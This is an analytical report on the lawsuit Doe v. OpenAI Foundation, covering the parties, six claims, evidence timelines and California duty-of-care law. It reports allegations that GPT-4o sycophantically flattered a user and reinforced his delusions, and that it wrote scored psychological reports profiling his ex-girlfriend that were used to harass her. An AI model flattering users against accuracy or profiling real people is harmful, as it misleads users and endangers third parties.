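# Doe v. OpenAI Foundation: the legal claims and remedies in a stalking victim's suit over ChatGPT

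## The lawsuit, its parties and the legal terms it turns on

*Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* is a civil lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court (case CGC-26-635725). A woman suing as Jane Doe filed it on April 9, 2026 against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT, and Doe alleges that GPT-4o, one of the models behind it, fed his delusions and wrote the false psychological reports that he used to harass her. She also alleges that OpenAI banned him, reinstated him a day later, and left his account open after she reported him in a November 13, 2025 email, which her lawyers call the Notice of Abuse. The central legal question is whether a chatbot's maker is liable to a non-user, meaning a person harmed through someone else's use of the product.

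### The parties and their lawyers

Doe lives in San Francisco. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) describes the man she accuses as a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. Her lawyers call him "the user" and keep his name and hers out of the public file. A day after the complaint, they requested emergency protection in Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which explains that they had given OpenAI both names and would ask the court to let Doe keep her pseudonym, to limit the risk of further threats. Because Doe did not sue the user, he cannot assert his own free speech rights in the case, a difficulty that the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy raised in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026).

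Doe sued four OpenAI entities, alleging that each played a different part in ChatGPT. OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI, Inc., is the nonprofit parent. She holds it responsible for the group's safety mission and for the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. OpenAI OpCo, LLC built and sold ChatGPT and ran the Pro subscription that the user had. OpenAI Holdings, LLC owns the intellectual property in the models. OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, was formed on October 28, 2025, when OpenAI restructured, and Doe sues it as the successor to the companies that designed and deployed ChatGPT. The fifth defendant, Altman, is the only individual. Doe alleges that he knowingly sped up GPT-4o's launch in 2024 by bypassing safety protocols.

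The restructuring date matters because the events fall on both sides of it. OpenAI banned and reinstated the user in August 2025, before OpenAI Group PBC existed, and Doe's email arrived about two weeks after its formation. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which opened a ChatGPT user's suit in the same court, describes the companies differently, treating OpenAI Group PBC as the new name of OpenAI OpCo, LLC. If that is right, Doe has named one company twice, which should do her case little harm. If her version is right, she needs the law of successor liability to hold the newer company liable for what the older one did in August. She brings every claim against all five defendants "jointly and severally", which means a plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any one of them.

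Edelson PC represents Doe; Ali Moghaddas signed the complaint, and Jay Edelson has spoken for her in public. Mayer Brown represents OpenAI. Doe's lawyers gave the court a contact list that includes seven Mayer Brown lawyers in four cities.

### GPT-4o and sycophancy

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024 and began adding it to ChatGPT the same day for both free and paying users. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) explains that the "o" stands for "omni" and that a single neural network handled text, images and audio.

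OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o more slowly. It removed the model in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026). Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The model was therefore completely gone from ChatGPT six days before Doe sued. Developers can still use it through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI plans to end that access on January 14, 2027.

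These dates matter for proof because Doe attributes most of the harmful output to GPT-4o, but ChatGPT also offered GPT-5 from August 2025. She had not seen the user's conversations when she sued. The account records should show which model produced each response.

Sycophancy, the behavior at the center of her product claims, is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Training can produce it. Developers have the model write responses, score them with several "reward signals", and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely, as OpenAI described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). If one signal is whether users liked an answer, and users tend to like agreement, training favors agreement.

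On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a GPT-4o update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further signal. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched the update because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable".

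Doe cites the episode, but it is limited evidence of cause because the faulty update was live for a few days and she complains of months of conversations. She therefore has to show that GPT-4o's ordinary versions behaved similarly. The episode is better evidence of what OpenAI knew, since by early May 2025 the company had publicly acknowledged that sycophantic behavior could raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

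### What a complaint is, and what follows it

A complaint is the document that opens a civil case. In it, the plaintiff sets out what she says happened, which legal rules she claims the defendants broke, and what she wants from the court. Doe's statements about GPT-4o, the user and OpenAI remain allegations until the defendants admit them or a court finds them true.

Some of her allegations are better supported than others. She has emails between the user and OpenAI, on which he blind-copied her, and the reports and letters he sent her. Her lawyers disclose in a footnote that she did not have the chat logs, and that they also drew on the user's own descriptions of his conversations and on visible changes in his beliefs and conduct. The emails about the ban are therefore fairly solid material for so early a stage, while the allegation that ChatGPT drove the user's delusions is an inference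 made without the conversations themselves. OpenAI's first public response addressed neither point. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the company was reviewing the filing and had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts".

Defendants in California have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, according to CEB, a publisher of guides for the state's lawyers. They can file an answer, which replies to each allegation and raises defenses. They can also file a demurrer, which argues that the complaint fails in law even if the facts it alleges are true. The judge assumes those facts only to rule on the demurrer, so OpenAI could win at that point without disputing any of them, and a ruling for Doe would not establish that they are true.

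In discovery, each side obtains documents and sworn answers from the other. The most valuable evidence for Doe would be the chat logs and OpenAI's internal records on the ban and the reinstatement. If the parties do not settle, the case goes to trial. Doe has demanded a jury, and the court had not set a trial date when she applied for emergency protection.

A plaintiff who cannot wait that long may ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A temporary restraining order (TRO) is a short emergency order that lasts until a fuller hearing, and a preliminary injunction lasts from that hearing until the court decides the case. Doe sought both, and on April 13 a judge granted a TRO that kept the user's account locked until May 6, as Bloomberg Government reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

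### The six claims

Doe pleads six causes of action, the legal grounds on which a court could hold the defendants liable:

1. *Negligent entrustment*: OpenAI supplied ChatGPT to a person it knew, or should have known, was likely to use it dangerously.
2. *Negligence*: OpenAI was careless in designing GPT-4o, in restoring the user's access and in failing to investigate her report.
3. *Strict product liability (design defect)*: ChatGPT had a flaw in how OpenAI planned it, present in every unit, that made it unsafe.
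4. *Strict product liability (failure to warn)*: OpenAI did not disclose dangers of ChatGPT that it knew or should have known.
5. *Negligence (failure to warn)*: a reasonably careful AI company would have given warnings, and OpenAI gave none, even after it had flagged this user.
6. *Violation of the Unfair Competition Law (UCL)*: OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair and fraudulent under Business and Professions Code section 17200, and included practicing psychology without a license.

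Doe wants compensation for emotional distress, damage to her reputation and lost income. She also wants punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish and deter, and an injunction that would change how ChatGPT works.

Negligence has four elements, which Doe's lawyers take from a 2024 appellate decision, *Huntsman-West Foundation v. Smith*: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused her injury, and she suffered actual damages. A duty of care is a legal obligation to act reasonably toward a given person. The state's standard jury instruction, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), requires a plaintiff to prove only that the defendant was negligent, that she was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. It omits duty because that is a question of law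 for the judge. OpenAI can therefore challenge duty by demurrer, long before trial, and the negligence claims fail if the judge finds no duty.

Under Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025), a plaintiff who sues over a product in negligence has to prove that the defendant was careless in designing or supplying it. In a strict liability claim for design defect, she can win even if the maker took every reasonable care, as long as the design was defective and caused her harm. Doe pleads two grounds for calling the design defective. She claims that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. But strict liability covers products, so she also has to persuade the court that a chatbot is one.

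Doe alleges failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. The strict liability claim depends mainly on what risks OpenAI knew or could have known about, while the negligence claim depends mainly on what a reasonably prudent company would have done about them. Doe alleges much the same facts for both.

### What changes when the plaintiff is not the user

OpenAI already faced suits from ChatGPT users and their families. Edelson PC filed one in August 2025 for the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In its overview of such cases, the firm calls it the first wrongful death lawsuit against the company (Edelson PC, 2026). The Raines sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Michael Lines,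 the user who sued on his own behalf, brought product, negligence and UCL claims that resemble Doe's. He did not plead negligent entrustment, which fits cases where the defendant gives a dangerous thing to someone other than the plaintiff.

A user who sues has normally accepted the company's terms of service, which often cap what the company owes or send disputes to private arbitration. Doe accepted no terms for the account that she says harmed her, so OpenAI would struggle to hold her to that account's terms. However, OpenAI also made her no promise that she could enforce as a contract. She cites its Usage Policies, which ban harassment and the profiling of individuals, as evidence that OpenAI should have recognized the user's conduct as dangerous. Negligence and strict liability do not require a contract, so her case depends on duties that the law imposes between strangers.

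California courts limit those duties by distinguishing misfeasance, creating or worsening a risk, from nonfeasance, failing to protect someone from a risk that others created. A plaintiff alleging nonfeasance generally needs to show a special relationship, such as that between therapist and patient, which can oblige one party to control or protect another. The distinction matters less to a user who says the product itself injured him, but Doe's allegations include both kinds of conduct. Designing GPT-4o and restoring the user's account look like acts, whereas failing to follow up on Doe's email looks more like an omission, unless a court treats it as part of OpenAI's continuing decision to supply the user with ChatGPT.

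The Raines' theory is that the chatbot's words harmed the person who read them. In Doe's case, the user made choices between the output and the injury when he sent the reports, left the voicemails and made the threats. Robert Tauler, a lawyer with no part in the case, called the causation "very attenuated" in Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026). But another person's wrongdoing does not automatically end a negligence claim. Under Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in the harm stays responsible even if someone else's conduct was too.

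How attenuated the causal chain is also depends on the injury. The chain to the threatening voicemail is long, running from flattering answers through a hardened delusion. The psychological reports are much more closely tied to the product, because Doe alleges that ChatGPT wrote them about her, by name, and the user only had to pass them on. Nathan Mubasher, another outside lawyer, called the claim about the reports "the most legally viable novel theory in this complaint". He found the reinstatement the most striking allegation because, he said, a human made that decision "with full information". Doe does allege that a member of the safety team reviewed the account before restoring it. OpenAI told the user only that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, not who looked at the account or how much of it they read.

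## From the breakup to the lawsuit: the ban, the reinstatement and the abuse report

Without the chat logs, Edelson PC's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) relies mainly on what the user sent or copied to Doe. On the day she sued, Doe swore to a shorter version of the story in *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026) and attached seven exhibits, mostly emails. The exhibits differ from her lawyers' account in several places.

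### The sleep apnea delusion

The breakup has no firm date. Dupré's article in the magazine Futurism, *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*, puts it in 2024, citing TechCrunch, and adds that the user turned to ChatGPT to talk it through. Doe's lawyers give no date. The exhibits suggest that the relationship ended more gradually. One of the reports about Doe places the "final rupture" in April 2025, and on July 13, 2025, the user was still emailing her to apologize for his insults and complain about her silence.

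By then he believed that he had solved sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and that his product would wipe out $2 trillion a year in revenue. He also feared for his life. Edelson PC alleges that GPT-4o built up these beliefs over months by praising his "remarkable breakthrough", telling him that he had drawn the attention of "powerful forces" and describing helicopters near his home as surveillance.

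The exhibits support only part of this. None of them contains the helicopter remark or the "powerful forces". Doe's lawyers also blame GPT-4o for making the user feel that it was "natural to look over your shoulder", but in the exhibits those words appear only in an email from the user, who presents them as his own. He may have picked up the phrase from the chatbot or used it first himself. In his July email he traced his fear to February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, though he said the fear was not continuous and had grown worse in recent months. OpenAI can use that date to argue that his illness predated ChatGPT. Doe would then have to show that ChatGPT made an existing delusion worse.

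On July 28, 2025, Doe wrote to him that he needed an outside perspective. Her lawyers say she urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. She may have done so elsewhere, but in this email, expecting him to ignore her advice, she told him to "use the tool you trust" and gave him a prompt that asked for a clinical analysis of the writer's mental state. He replied on August 2 that she had sent him the same prompt before, and that he had already used and improved it. Some of the reports may therefore have come from a prompt that Doe gave him. OpenAI's lawyers are unlikely to overlook this, although her prompt asked about his state of mind, not hers.

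In the same reply he wrote that ChatGPT "scores me as a level 10 in sanity". He said it had once told him that he was "metabolically broken", but had changed its answer after "thousands of hours" of his input. This is a secondhand description of chats that Doe had never seen. If it is accurate, it fits her theory of sycophancy, since the model's answers first contradicted him and then shifted to agree with him after prolonged pressure. OpenAI could also use it to argue that he kept steering the model until he got the answer he wanted.

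The allegation that ChatGPT compared him to a team of nine specialists has better support. Doe attached "Top Level Skills", a list ChatGPT wrote at the user's request, which credits him with work that would normally take nine professionals and assures any auditor that "you won't find gaps".

### The reports about Doe

Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT generated dozens of psychological reports about Doe, which the user sent to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. The complaint includes excerpts from four:

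| Report | Content alleged | Attached to Doe's declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| *Pathology by Projection: The Diagnostic Misuse Report* | Her attempts to get him help recast as "weaponized concern" and "covert psychological abuse" | Yes |
| *Mirror of Divergence: Psychoanalytic Interactions Profile* | A "Final Integrity Score" of 96% for him and 26% for her | No |
| *[Doe] Behavioral Score Report — Strict Mode Edition* | Scores for her on twelve dimensions, including "Ethical Boundary Integrity", and a final 26%, "D- equivalent" | No |
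| *Reputation, Remittance, and Rupture: The [Doe] Dynamic* | A case study blaming the breakup on her fear for her reputation | Yes |

The two attached reports are printouts of ChatGPT pages with a banner warning of user-generated content. This is good evidence that ChatGPT produced them, though the printouts include neither the user's prompts nor the name of the model. *Reputation, Remittance, and Rupture* discusses Doe's family and finances, lists an "Analytical AI Framework" at $3,000 an hour as co-author, and claims to use a clinical citation style that does not exist. It closes with an offer to prepare "a PDF version for distribution". That offer may help Doe more than the scores do if she wants to show that ChatGPT did more than repeat a private grievance.

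The scored reports have indirect support. In November 2025, five months before she sued, Doe wrote to OpenAI that one report had scored her "31.2 out of 120", which is exactly 26 percent. A total of 120 would fit twelve dimensions worth ten points each. The user's 96 percent is harder to confirm, but in his August 2 email he mentioned a "numeric disparity" between his report and hers.

The evidence for when he made the reports is weaker. Doe swore that he began them after she tried to intervene. In a November email, she complained of seven months of abuse, which implies it began in April, but she also wrote that it began in "approximately June". Neither attached report is dated, and the latest event in either is from April 2025. The exhibits therefore do not prove that he made more reports after OpenAI restored his account in late August. Doe swore that he did, and she needs to establish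 this because the reinstatement could only have caused later harm.

### The ban of August 28 and its reversal

On August 28, 2025, OpenAI told the user it was deactivating his access because it had identified ongoing activity in his account that violated its policy on "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed. At 1:44 p.m. that day, OpenAI rejected his appeal, writing that it had carefully reviewed the account and would consider no more appeals. At 12:13 p.m. the next day, it emailed him that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, apologized for the inconvenience and said his account was open again.

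The exhibits include a detail that Doe's lawyers leave out. The user thanked OpenAI for "enabling account after my second appeal" and complained in the same message that it had spent only 33 minutes on the first. So OpenAI took up an appeal that it had said it would not consider, and the user may have given it new information. It did not simply change its mind overnight, contrary to what the complaint suggests. The exhibits do not include the text of the second appeal.

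Edelson PC is also careless with some details of these two days. A heading in the complaint dates the reinstatement two days after the ban, but the text below it and the emails date it one day after. The complaint alleges that a safety reviewer decided the ban was a "mistake", in quotation marks, but OpenAI's email does not contain that word. The allegation that the reviewer was human has no visible source in the emails. The complaint also places OpenAI's acknowledgment of the appeal before the August 28 refusal, but the only copy in the exhibits is timed 2:33 p.m. on August 29, over two hours after the reinstatement. That copy may belong to a later request.

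The biggest gap in the evidence is what triggered the ban, since no exhibit contains anything about weapons. The user suspected the AI's use of the word "aerosolized", and his files included a paper on breathing and "aerosol mechanics". A classifier for chemical or biological weapons could plausibly have flagged such material by mistake. If it did, OpenAI may have been right to lift the ban, and the flag would be poor evidence that he was dangerous to Doe. Her lawyers argue that his later arrest, on charges that included bomb threats, confirmed the flag, but a bomb threat in January is not evidence of what he typed in August. A stronger argument for Doe is that, even if the flag was false, anyone who reviewed the account properly could have come across the reports about her.

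### His emails to OpenAI

After the reinstatement, the user still wanted his paid Pro subscription back, a more senior contact, and the exact words that had caused the ban. More than 48 hours after the reinstatement, he complained that he was still blocked and pasted in an error message that described the account as deactivated.

One of these emails linked to a ChatGPT conversation that he called "AI scientific research" and traced to "the greatest relational abuse" of his life. Edelson PC alleges that the link opened the *Behavioral Score Report*, which had Doe's full name in the title, and so gave OpenAI direct notice that he was targeting her. The link would have given notice only if someone at OpenAI opened it. The rest of the email was about a subscription. On August 31, a support agent who signed as Danica replied with login advice and asked for a screen recording.

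He replied in September with emails that were alarming in themselves. He begged for a phone call, called the problem "a matter of life or death" and said he was writing about 215 scientific papers, so fast that he had no time to read them. He pasted in about a hundred file names, with comments in capitals. Doe's lawyers count these emails, OpenAI's own flag and Doe's report as three signals that OpenAI had received by mid-November. They also allege that OpenAI then restored his full Pro access, but the user wrote that he had "re-purchased" it.

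### The "Violence list expansion" screenshot

Around September 25, 2025, the user sent Doe a screenshot of his ChatGPT account. The open window showed the code for a web page containing a letter about children who cannot breathe. According to Edelson PC, the list of other conversations included "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Doe did not notice the titles at the time, so she could not mention them when she reported him in November.

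Her lawyers place this evidence at three different points in the timeline. Early in the complaint, they say both conversations were already in the account when the safety reviewer examined it in August. Later in the complaint, they cite the titles as proof that the user grew worse after OpenAI reinstated him. In the application for emergency protection, Edelson PC places the screenshot after Doe's November report. The screenshot proves only that the conversations existed by late September. If "Violence list expansion" began after August 29, the reviewer could not have seen it, and the accusation that OpenAI restored the account despite it fails.

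The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that the title "Fetal suffocation calculation" may be less sinister than it sounds and refer to the user's theory that a mother's sleep apnea suffocates her fetus, but calls this guesswork. The guess has good support in his file list, which includes "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea" and an analysis of the claim that 400 million such asphyxiations happen every night, the kind of figure one would ask a chatbot to calculate. Nothing in his files similarly explains "Violence list expansion". That title is worrying, but only the conversation itself could show whether he was planning violence.

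### The Notice of Abuse and OpenAI's reply

On November 13, 2025, the user sent OpenAI an email headed "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY" and blind-copied Doe. He claimed that the medical industry had corrupted a century of writing on human breathing, and that OpenAI should know about it "at the highest levels". At 10:39 that morning, Doe forwarded the email to OpenAI's safety and support addresses, copied the FBI and the San Francisco police, and added her Notice of Abuse.

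Doe gave the user's name and email address and described him as her "ex-boyfriend and stalker". She wrote that he had used ChatGPT to humiliate her in public and had sent a scored psychological analysis of her to her family, friends, business associates and managers, and to his own family. She said ChatGPT amplified the harassment by letting him produce far more material than he could have without it, and by validating his delusions with authoritative-sounding documents, which made his stalking "more extreme and unpredictable". She reported severe distress and anxiety attacks. She asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and preserve his data, and offered to supply more documentation.

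Doe's email described the harassment in specific terms but reported no threat of violence. It also left out the August ban, which she knew about from his emails. Both omissions limit what she can argue OpenAI should have foreseen from her report alone. However, OpenAI could have used the details she gave to find the ban in its own records. Whether it had a legal duty to look is an issue in the negligence claims.

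A support agent who signed as Jomar replied the next afternoon. The agent called Doe's report "extremely serious and troubling", wrote that OpenAI was carefully reviewing it, and invited her to send more documents. The agent also told her that privacy reasons prevented OpenAI from discussing action against individual users. Doe's lawyers omit that sentence. They also allege that OpenAI promised "appropriate action", but the agent wrote only that OpenAI takes such action where it identifies violations.

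Doe heard nothing more, but given the privacy caveat, that alone would prove little. She swore that later messages showed he still had access, but she attached none of them. The best evidence that OpenAI had not banned him is its April 2026 announcement that it had suspended his accounts, since that implies they had been open.

### The threats

Two days after the report, the user left Doe a voicemail accusing her of harming young women. In another on December 30, he said he had no idea whether someone had put her "6 feet under". The next day he warned that she did not have much time to avoid prison or to walk away "with your legs intact". Later that day he sent her and her family a message telling them that she had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive. He had written it in Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. On January 6, 2026, he texted her, "Who is going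 to kill you?"

Doe described these messages under oath from personal knowledge, though she attached no recordings or screenshots of them. She also swore that he impersonated her company email address, contacted her former employers and disclosed private medical information. She had panic attacks, changed her daily routine, obtained an emergency protective order and considered suicide.

ChatGPT's role in the threats is much less certain than its role in the reports. Edelson PC's emergency application cites Doe's declaration to support the claim that the user encoded the Base64 message with ChatGPT. In the cited passage, Doe swore only that he sent the message and told the family to paste it into "any AI" to decode it. Many free tools can also encode Base64. The voicemails and the text didn't require AI, so Doe has to connect them to OpenAI through the effect of the user's ChatGPT conversations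 on his state of mind.

### The arrest and the release

Police arrested the user in January 2026, less than two weeks after that text, according to Edelson PC. He faced four felony counts covering bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Edelson PC also mentions a separate warrant for misdemeanor electronic harassment and stalking, which is much closer to his alleged conduct toward Doe. Neither filing identifies the victims of the alleged felonies or describes any use of ChatGPT to commit them. Doe swore only to her "understanding" that police had arrested him and that a court had ordered his release. The application relies on a declaration by one of her lawyers, Ari Scharg, for the details.

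The criminal court found him incompetent to stand trial, which generally means that a defendant's mental condition prevents him from understanding the case or helping with his defense. It ordered him committed to a mental health facility, but the state took too long to move him there from jail. The court ordered his release on April 8, 2026. The case ended without a verdict on what he did. Doe's lawyers state in the application that the charges were dismissed because the delay had violated his constitutional rights.

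Accounts differ on where he was at the time. Bloomberg Government reported that he had left a mental health facility, but the application describes a delayed transfer, which suggests he was still in the county jail. Doe's lawyers also suggest that OpenAI could have helped keep him confined by giving prosecutors his chat logs, but they do not explain how more evidence against him would have fixed the problem of a late transfer.

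### The April suspension and OpenAI's statements

Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI's lawyers on April 8, the day of the release order. Bloomberg Government reported OpenAI's statement that it suspended the account that day, when it was first informed of the situation. Edelson PC says that OpenAI agreed on April 9 to suspend the account, after Doe's side had given notice that it would seek an emergency order. The complaint filed that day alleges that the account was still open. Both dates could be right if OpenAI locked the account on April 8 and told Doe's lawyers a day later, and the account records should show whether it did. OpenAI's claim that it was "first informed" in April is harder to accept, because its support staff had answered Doe's report in November, though the company may have meant that it was first informed of the user's release.

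On April 10, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the suspension and told Bloomberg Government that the company had continued to train ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm conversations down and guide people toward real-world support, and that it was working with mental health clinicians. The spokesperson did not explain why OpenAI had reversed the August ban or what it had done with Doe's report. Soon afterward, Dupré quoted J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of Doe's lawyers, as saying that the user had threatened Doe again since his release, and that OpenAI could provide information about his location and plans if it were willing to cooperate.

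## The negligence claims: whether OpenAI owed a duty to someone who was not its user

Three of Doe's six claims are for negligent entrustment, general negligence and negligent failure to warn, and all three require that OpenAI owed her a duty of care. California courts presume a duty when the defendant's own conduct endangered the plaintiff, but presume no duty when the defendant only failed to protect her from someone else. Doe accuses OpenAI of both, so a judge could find that the company owed her a duty in making one decision but not another.

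### What OpenAI allegedly did wrong

In the entrustment claim, Edelson PC argues that OpenAI had to take reasonable care in deciding whether to provide, restore or continue a person's access to ChatGPT. OpenAI allegedly failed to do so when it restored the user's account in August 2025, and again when it left the account open after Doe's report in November. The general negligence claim covers the same two decisions and adds the design of GPT-4o. The failure-to-warn claim is mainly that OpenAI should have warned the public about risks such as ChatGPT reinforcing delusions and producing authoritative-looking psychological analyses of real people. It also covers OpenAI's alleged failure to issue a "corrective warning" after flagging this user.

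When Doe's lawyers sought emergency protection the next day, they relied on general negligence alone. In Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), they divide OpenAI's conduct into three breaches:

1. *Design*: OpenAI built GPT-4o to validate delusions and sustain dangerous conversations, and removed a safeguard that had required the system to reject false premises.
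2. *Silence*: OpenAI told neither Doe nor anyone else that it had flagged the user, although his chat logs named specific targets.
3. *Reinstatement and inaction*: OpenAI restored his access after its own systems had found him dangerous, then ignored Doe's report.

The allegation that OpenAI did not notify Doe is the weakest of these for her personally. The chat logs probably contain her name, given the reports about her, but the user had blind-copied her on his emails about the ban. A notice that OpenAI had flagged him would therefore have told her nothing new. It could have helped her only if the logs also contained plans she did not know about.

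### The general duty and its limits

Civil Code section 1714, in force since 1872, makes everyone responsible for injuries that they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The leading decision on exceptions to it is by Justice Peters (1968), in *Rowland v. Christian*. A guest severed tendons and nerves in his hand when a cracked tap handle broke in his host's bathroom. She had known about the crack for two weeks and, by his account, had not told him. Under the older rules, a host owed a social guest little more than to avoid injuring him deliberately. Peters abandoned those rules and held that courts should exempt people from the general duty only where public policy clearly supports it. He listed seven main considerations, now known as the *Rowland* factors:

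- how foreseeable the harm to the plaintiff was
- how certain it is that she suffered injury
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to that injury
- how much moral blame the conduct deserves
- whether a duty would help prevent future harm
- what burden a duty would place on the defendant, and what it would mean for the community
- whether insurance for the risk is available, and at what cost

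Foreseeable harm does not always create a duty. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks, Inc.*, the California Supreme Court held that employers do not owe their employees' households a duty of care to prevent the spread of COVID-19. Justice Corrigan's opinion accepted that such infections were foreseeable but concluded that a duty would place an "intolerable burden" on employers and society. According to CalChamber's *California Employers Owe No Duty of Care to Household Members*, the court sorted the *Rowland* factors into two groups, foreseeability and public policy, and described the second as more forward-looking. The court based its decision on policy, fearing liability heavy enough to destroy businesses. The law firm Manatt's *Employer Not Liable for Employee's Spouse's COVID-19* also quotes the court's concern that suits would be "hard to prove and difficult to cull early in the proceedings".

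OpenAI can also argue that anyone harassed by a ChatGPT user could sue, and that the proof would lie in months of private conversation. This argument works well against the design theory, which could apply to every user of GPT-4o. It is less convincing against a duty that begins only when a company has banned a particular person or received a victim's report about him, because far fewer people could invoke that duty.

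### Acts, omissions and the two-step test

In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, Justice Kruger (2021) explained how the *Rowland* factors apply when a third party did the harm. Three women alleged that their taekwondo coach had sexually abused them for years when they were teenagers. They sued USA Taekwondo, the sport's national governing body, and the US Olympic Committee, which oversaw it, for failing to protect them. They argued that a court could create a duty directly from the *Rowland* factors. Kruger rejected this, holding that plaintiffs must first show a special relationship or some other circumstance that creates a duty to protect. If they do, the court then uses the *Rowland* factors to decide whether policy should limit that duty.

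A plaintiff who fails at the first step cannot use the factors to establish a duty, however foreseeable the harm was. Someone who comes across a drowning stranger generally has no legal duty to help. Kruger gave two main reasons for keeping this rule: people should be free to choose whether to help, and courts would struggle to decide who is liable when fifty bystanders all do nothing.

At the second step, judges consider a whole category of cases, not only the parties in front of them, so much depends on how the lawyers define the category. An exemption looks sensible if the category is chatbot makers and everyone their users might hurt, but the burden of a duty looks much smaller if the category is companies that keep serving a man after his victim has reported him by name.

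Doe does not need the first step if OpenAI itself increased the danger to her, because the general duty then applies. A footnote in *Brown* may be the opinion's most useful passage for her on this point. In it, Kruger called the terms misfeasance and nonfeasance imprecise and wrote that the proper question is whether the defendant's "entire conduct created a risk of harm". A driver who fails to brake is not a bystander, even though he has failed to act. Doe can argue that OpenAI was in the driver's position because it built GPT-4o, sold the user a subscription, restored his account and kept it running after her report. OpenAI would prefer to treat her November report separately, as a stranger's request for protection from a man it did not control. Justice Cuéllar, concurring in *Brown*, acknowledged that the line between a bystander and someone who creates a risk can be subtle and hard to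 apply.

If the judge takes OpenAI's view of November, Doe needs to show a special relationship, either between OpenAI and her or between OpenAI and the user. The first would have to give her a right to expect protection, but she had no relationship with the company before her email. The second would have to involve an ability to control the user's conduct. This argument is more promising for Doe because USA Taekwondo was in a somewhat similar position to OpenAI. It had registered the coach, disciplined him and finally banned him, and the Court of Appeal held that these facts were enough to allege control. USA Taekwondo had also suspended him temporarily but still let him coach at its competitions for months before the ban. The Olympic Committee, which had power only over USA Taekwondo, owed no duty. Kruger approved the Court of Appeal's method but took no position on whether that court had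 applied it correctly.

But a coaching ban removes a coach's access to athletes, while a ChatGPT ban would have left the user with his phone, his email and Doe's contact details. OpenAI had real control over whether he could produce reports with ChatGPT, but very little over his voicemails.

*Brown* mentions one more possible basis for a duty, which is that a person who chooses to help someone has to do so with reasonable care. OpenAI told Doe on November 14 that it was carefully reviewing her report, but her lawyers do not plead this theory by name. In the police cases that Kruger cites, it mattered whether officers had invited the plaintiff to depend on them. Doe would have difficulty claiming that she depended on OpenAI, because she had copied the FBI and the San Francisco police on her report.

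### A highway stop and a radio contest

Doe's lawyers try to avoid having to prove a special relationship by arguing that OpenAI put her in danger. They rely mainly on *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), an opinion by Chief Justice George. A motorcycle officer stopped a speeding car and directed it into the center median of a highway. Minutes later a pickup truck drifted into the median and hit the car, seriously injuring the four people inside. The Highway Patrol argued that the officer had merely failed to protect them from the truck's driver. George disagreed, because the officer had placed them where the truck could hit them. He wrote that the general duty of care includes a duty not to expose people to an unreasonable risk from a third person's foreseeable conduct. He left it to a jury to decide whether the officer had been careless.

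Edelson PC's quotation of this rule replaces the words "including the reasonably foreseeable negligent conduct" with an ellipsis. Those words do not narrow the rule, since "including" leaves room for other kinds of conduct, but they are a reminder that the truck driver was careless, whereas Doe's ex-boyfriend acted on purpose. The officer also chose where the injured people would be, while OpenAI never directed Doe to do anything.

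*Lugtu* may help Doe more on breach. The Highway Patrol's safety manual favored stops on the right shoulder, and George held that a jury could treat the manual as evidence of carelessness, although it did not set the legal standard. That ruling applied a statute on government manuals, but Doe wants to use OpenAI's Usage Policies in much the same way, as evidence of what a careful company would have done about a user who was scoring and profiling his ex-girlfriend.

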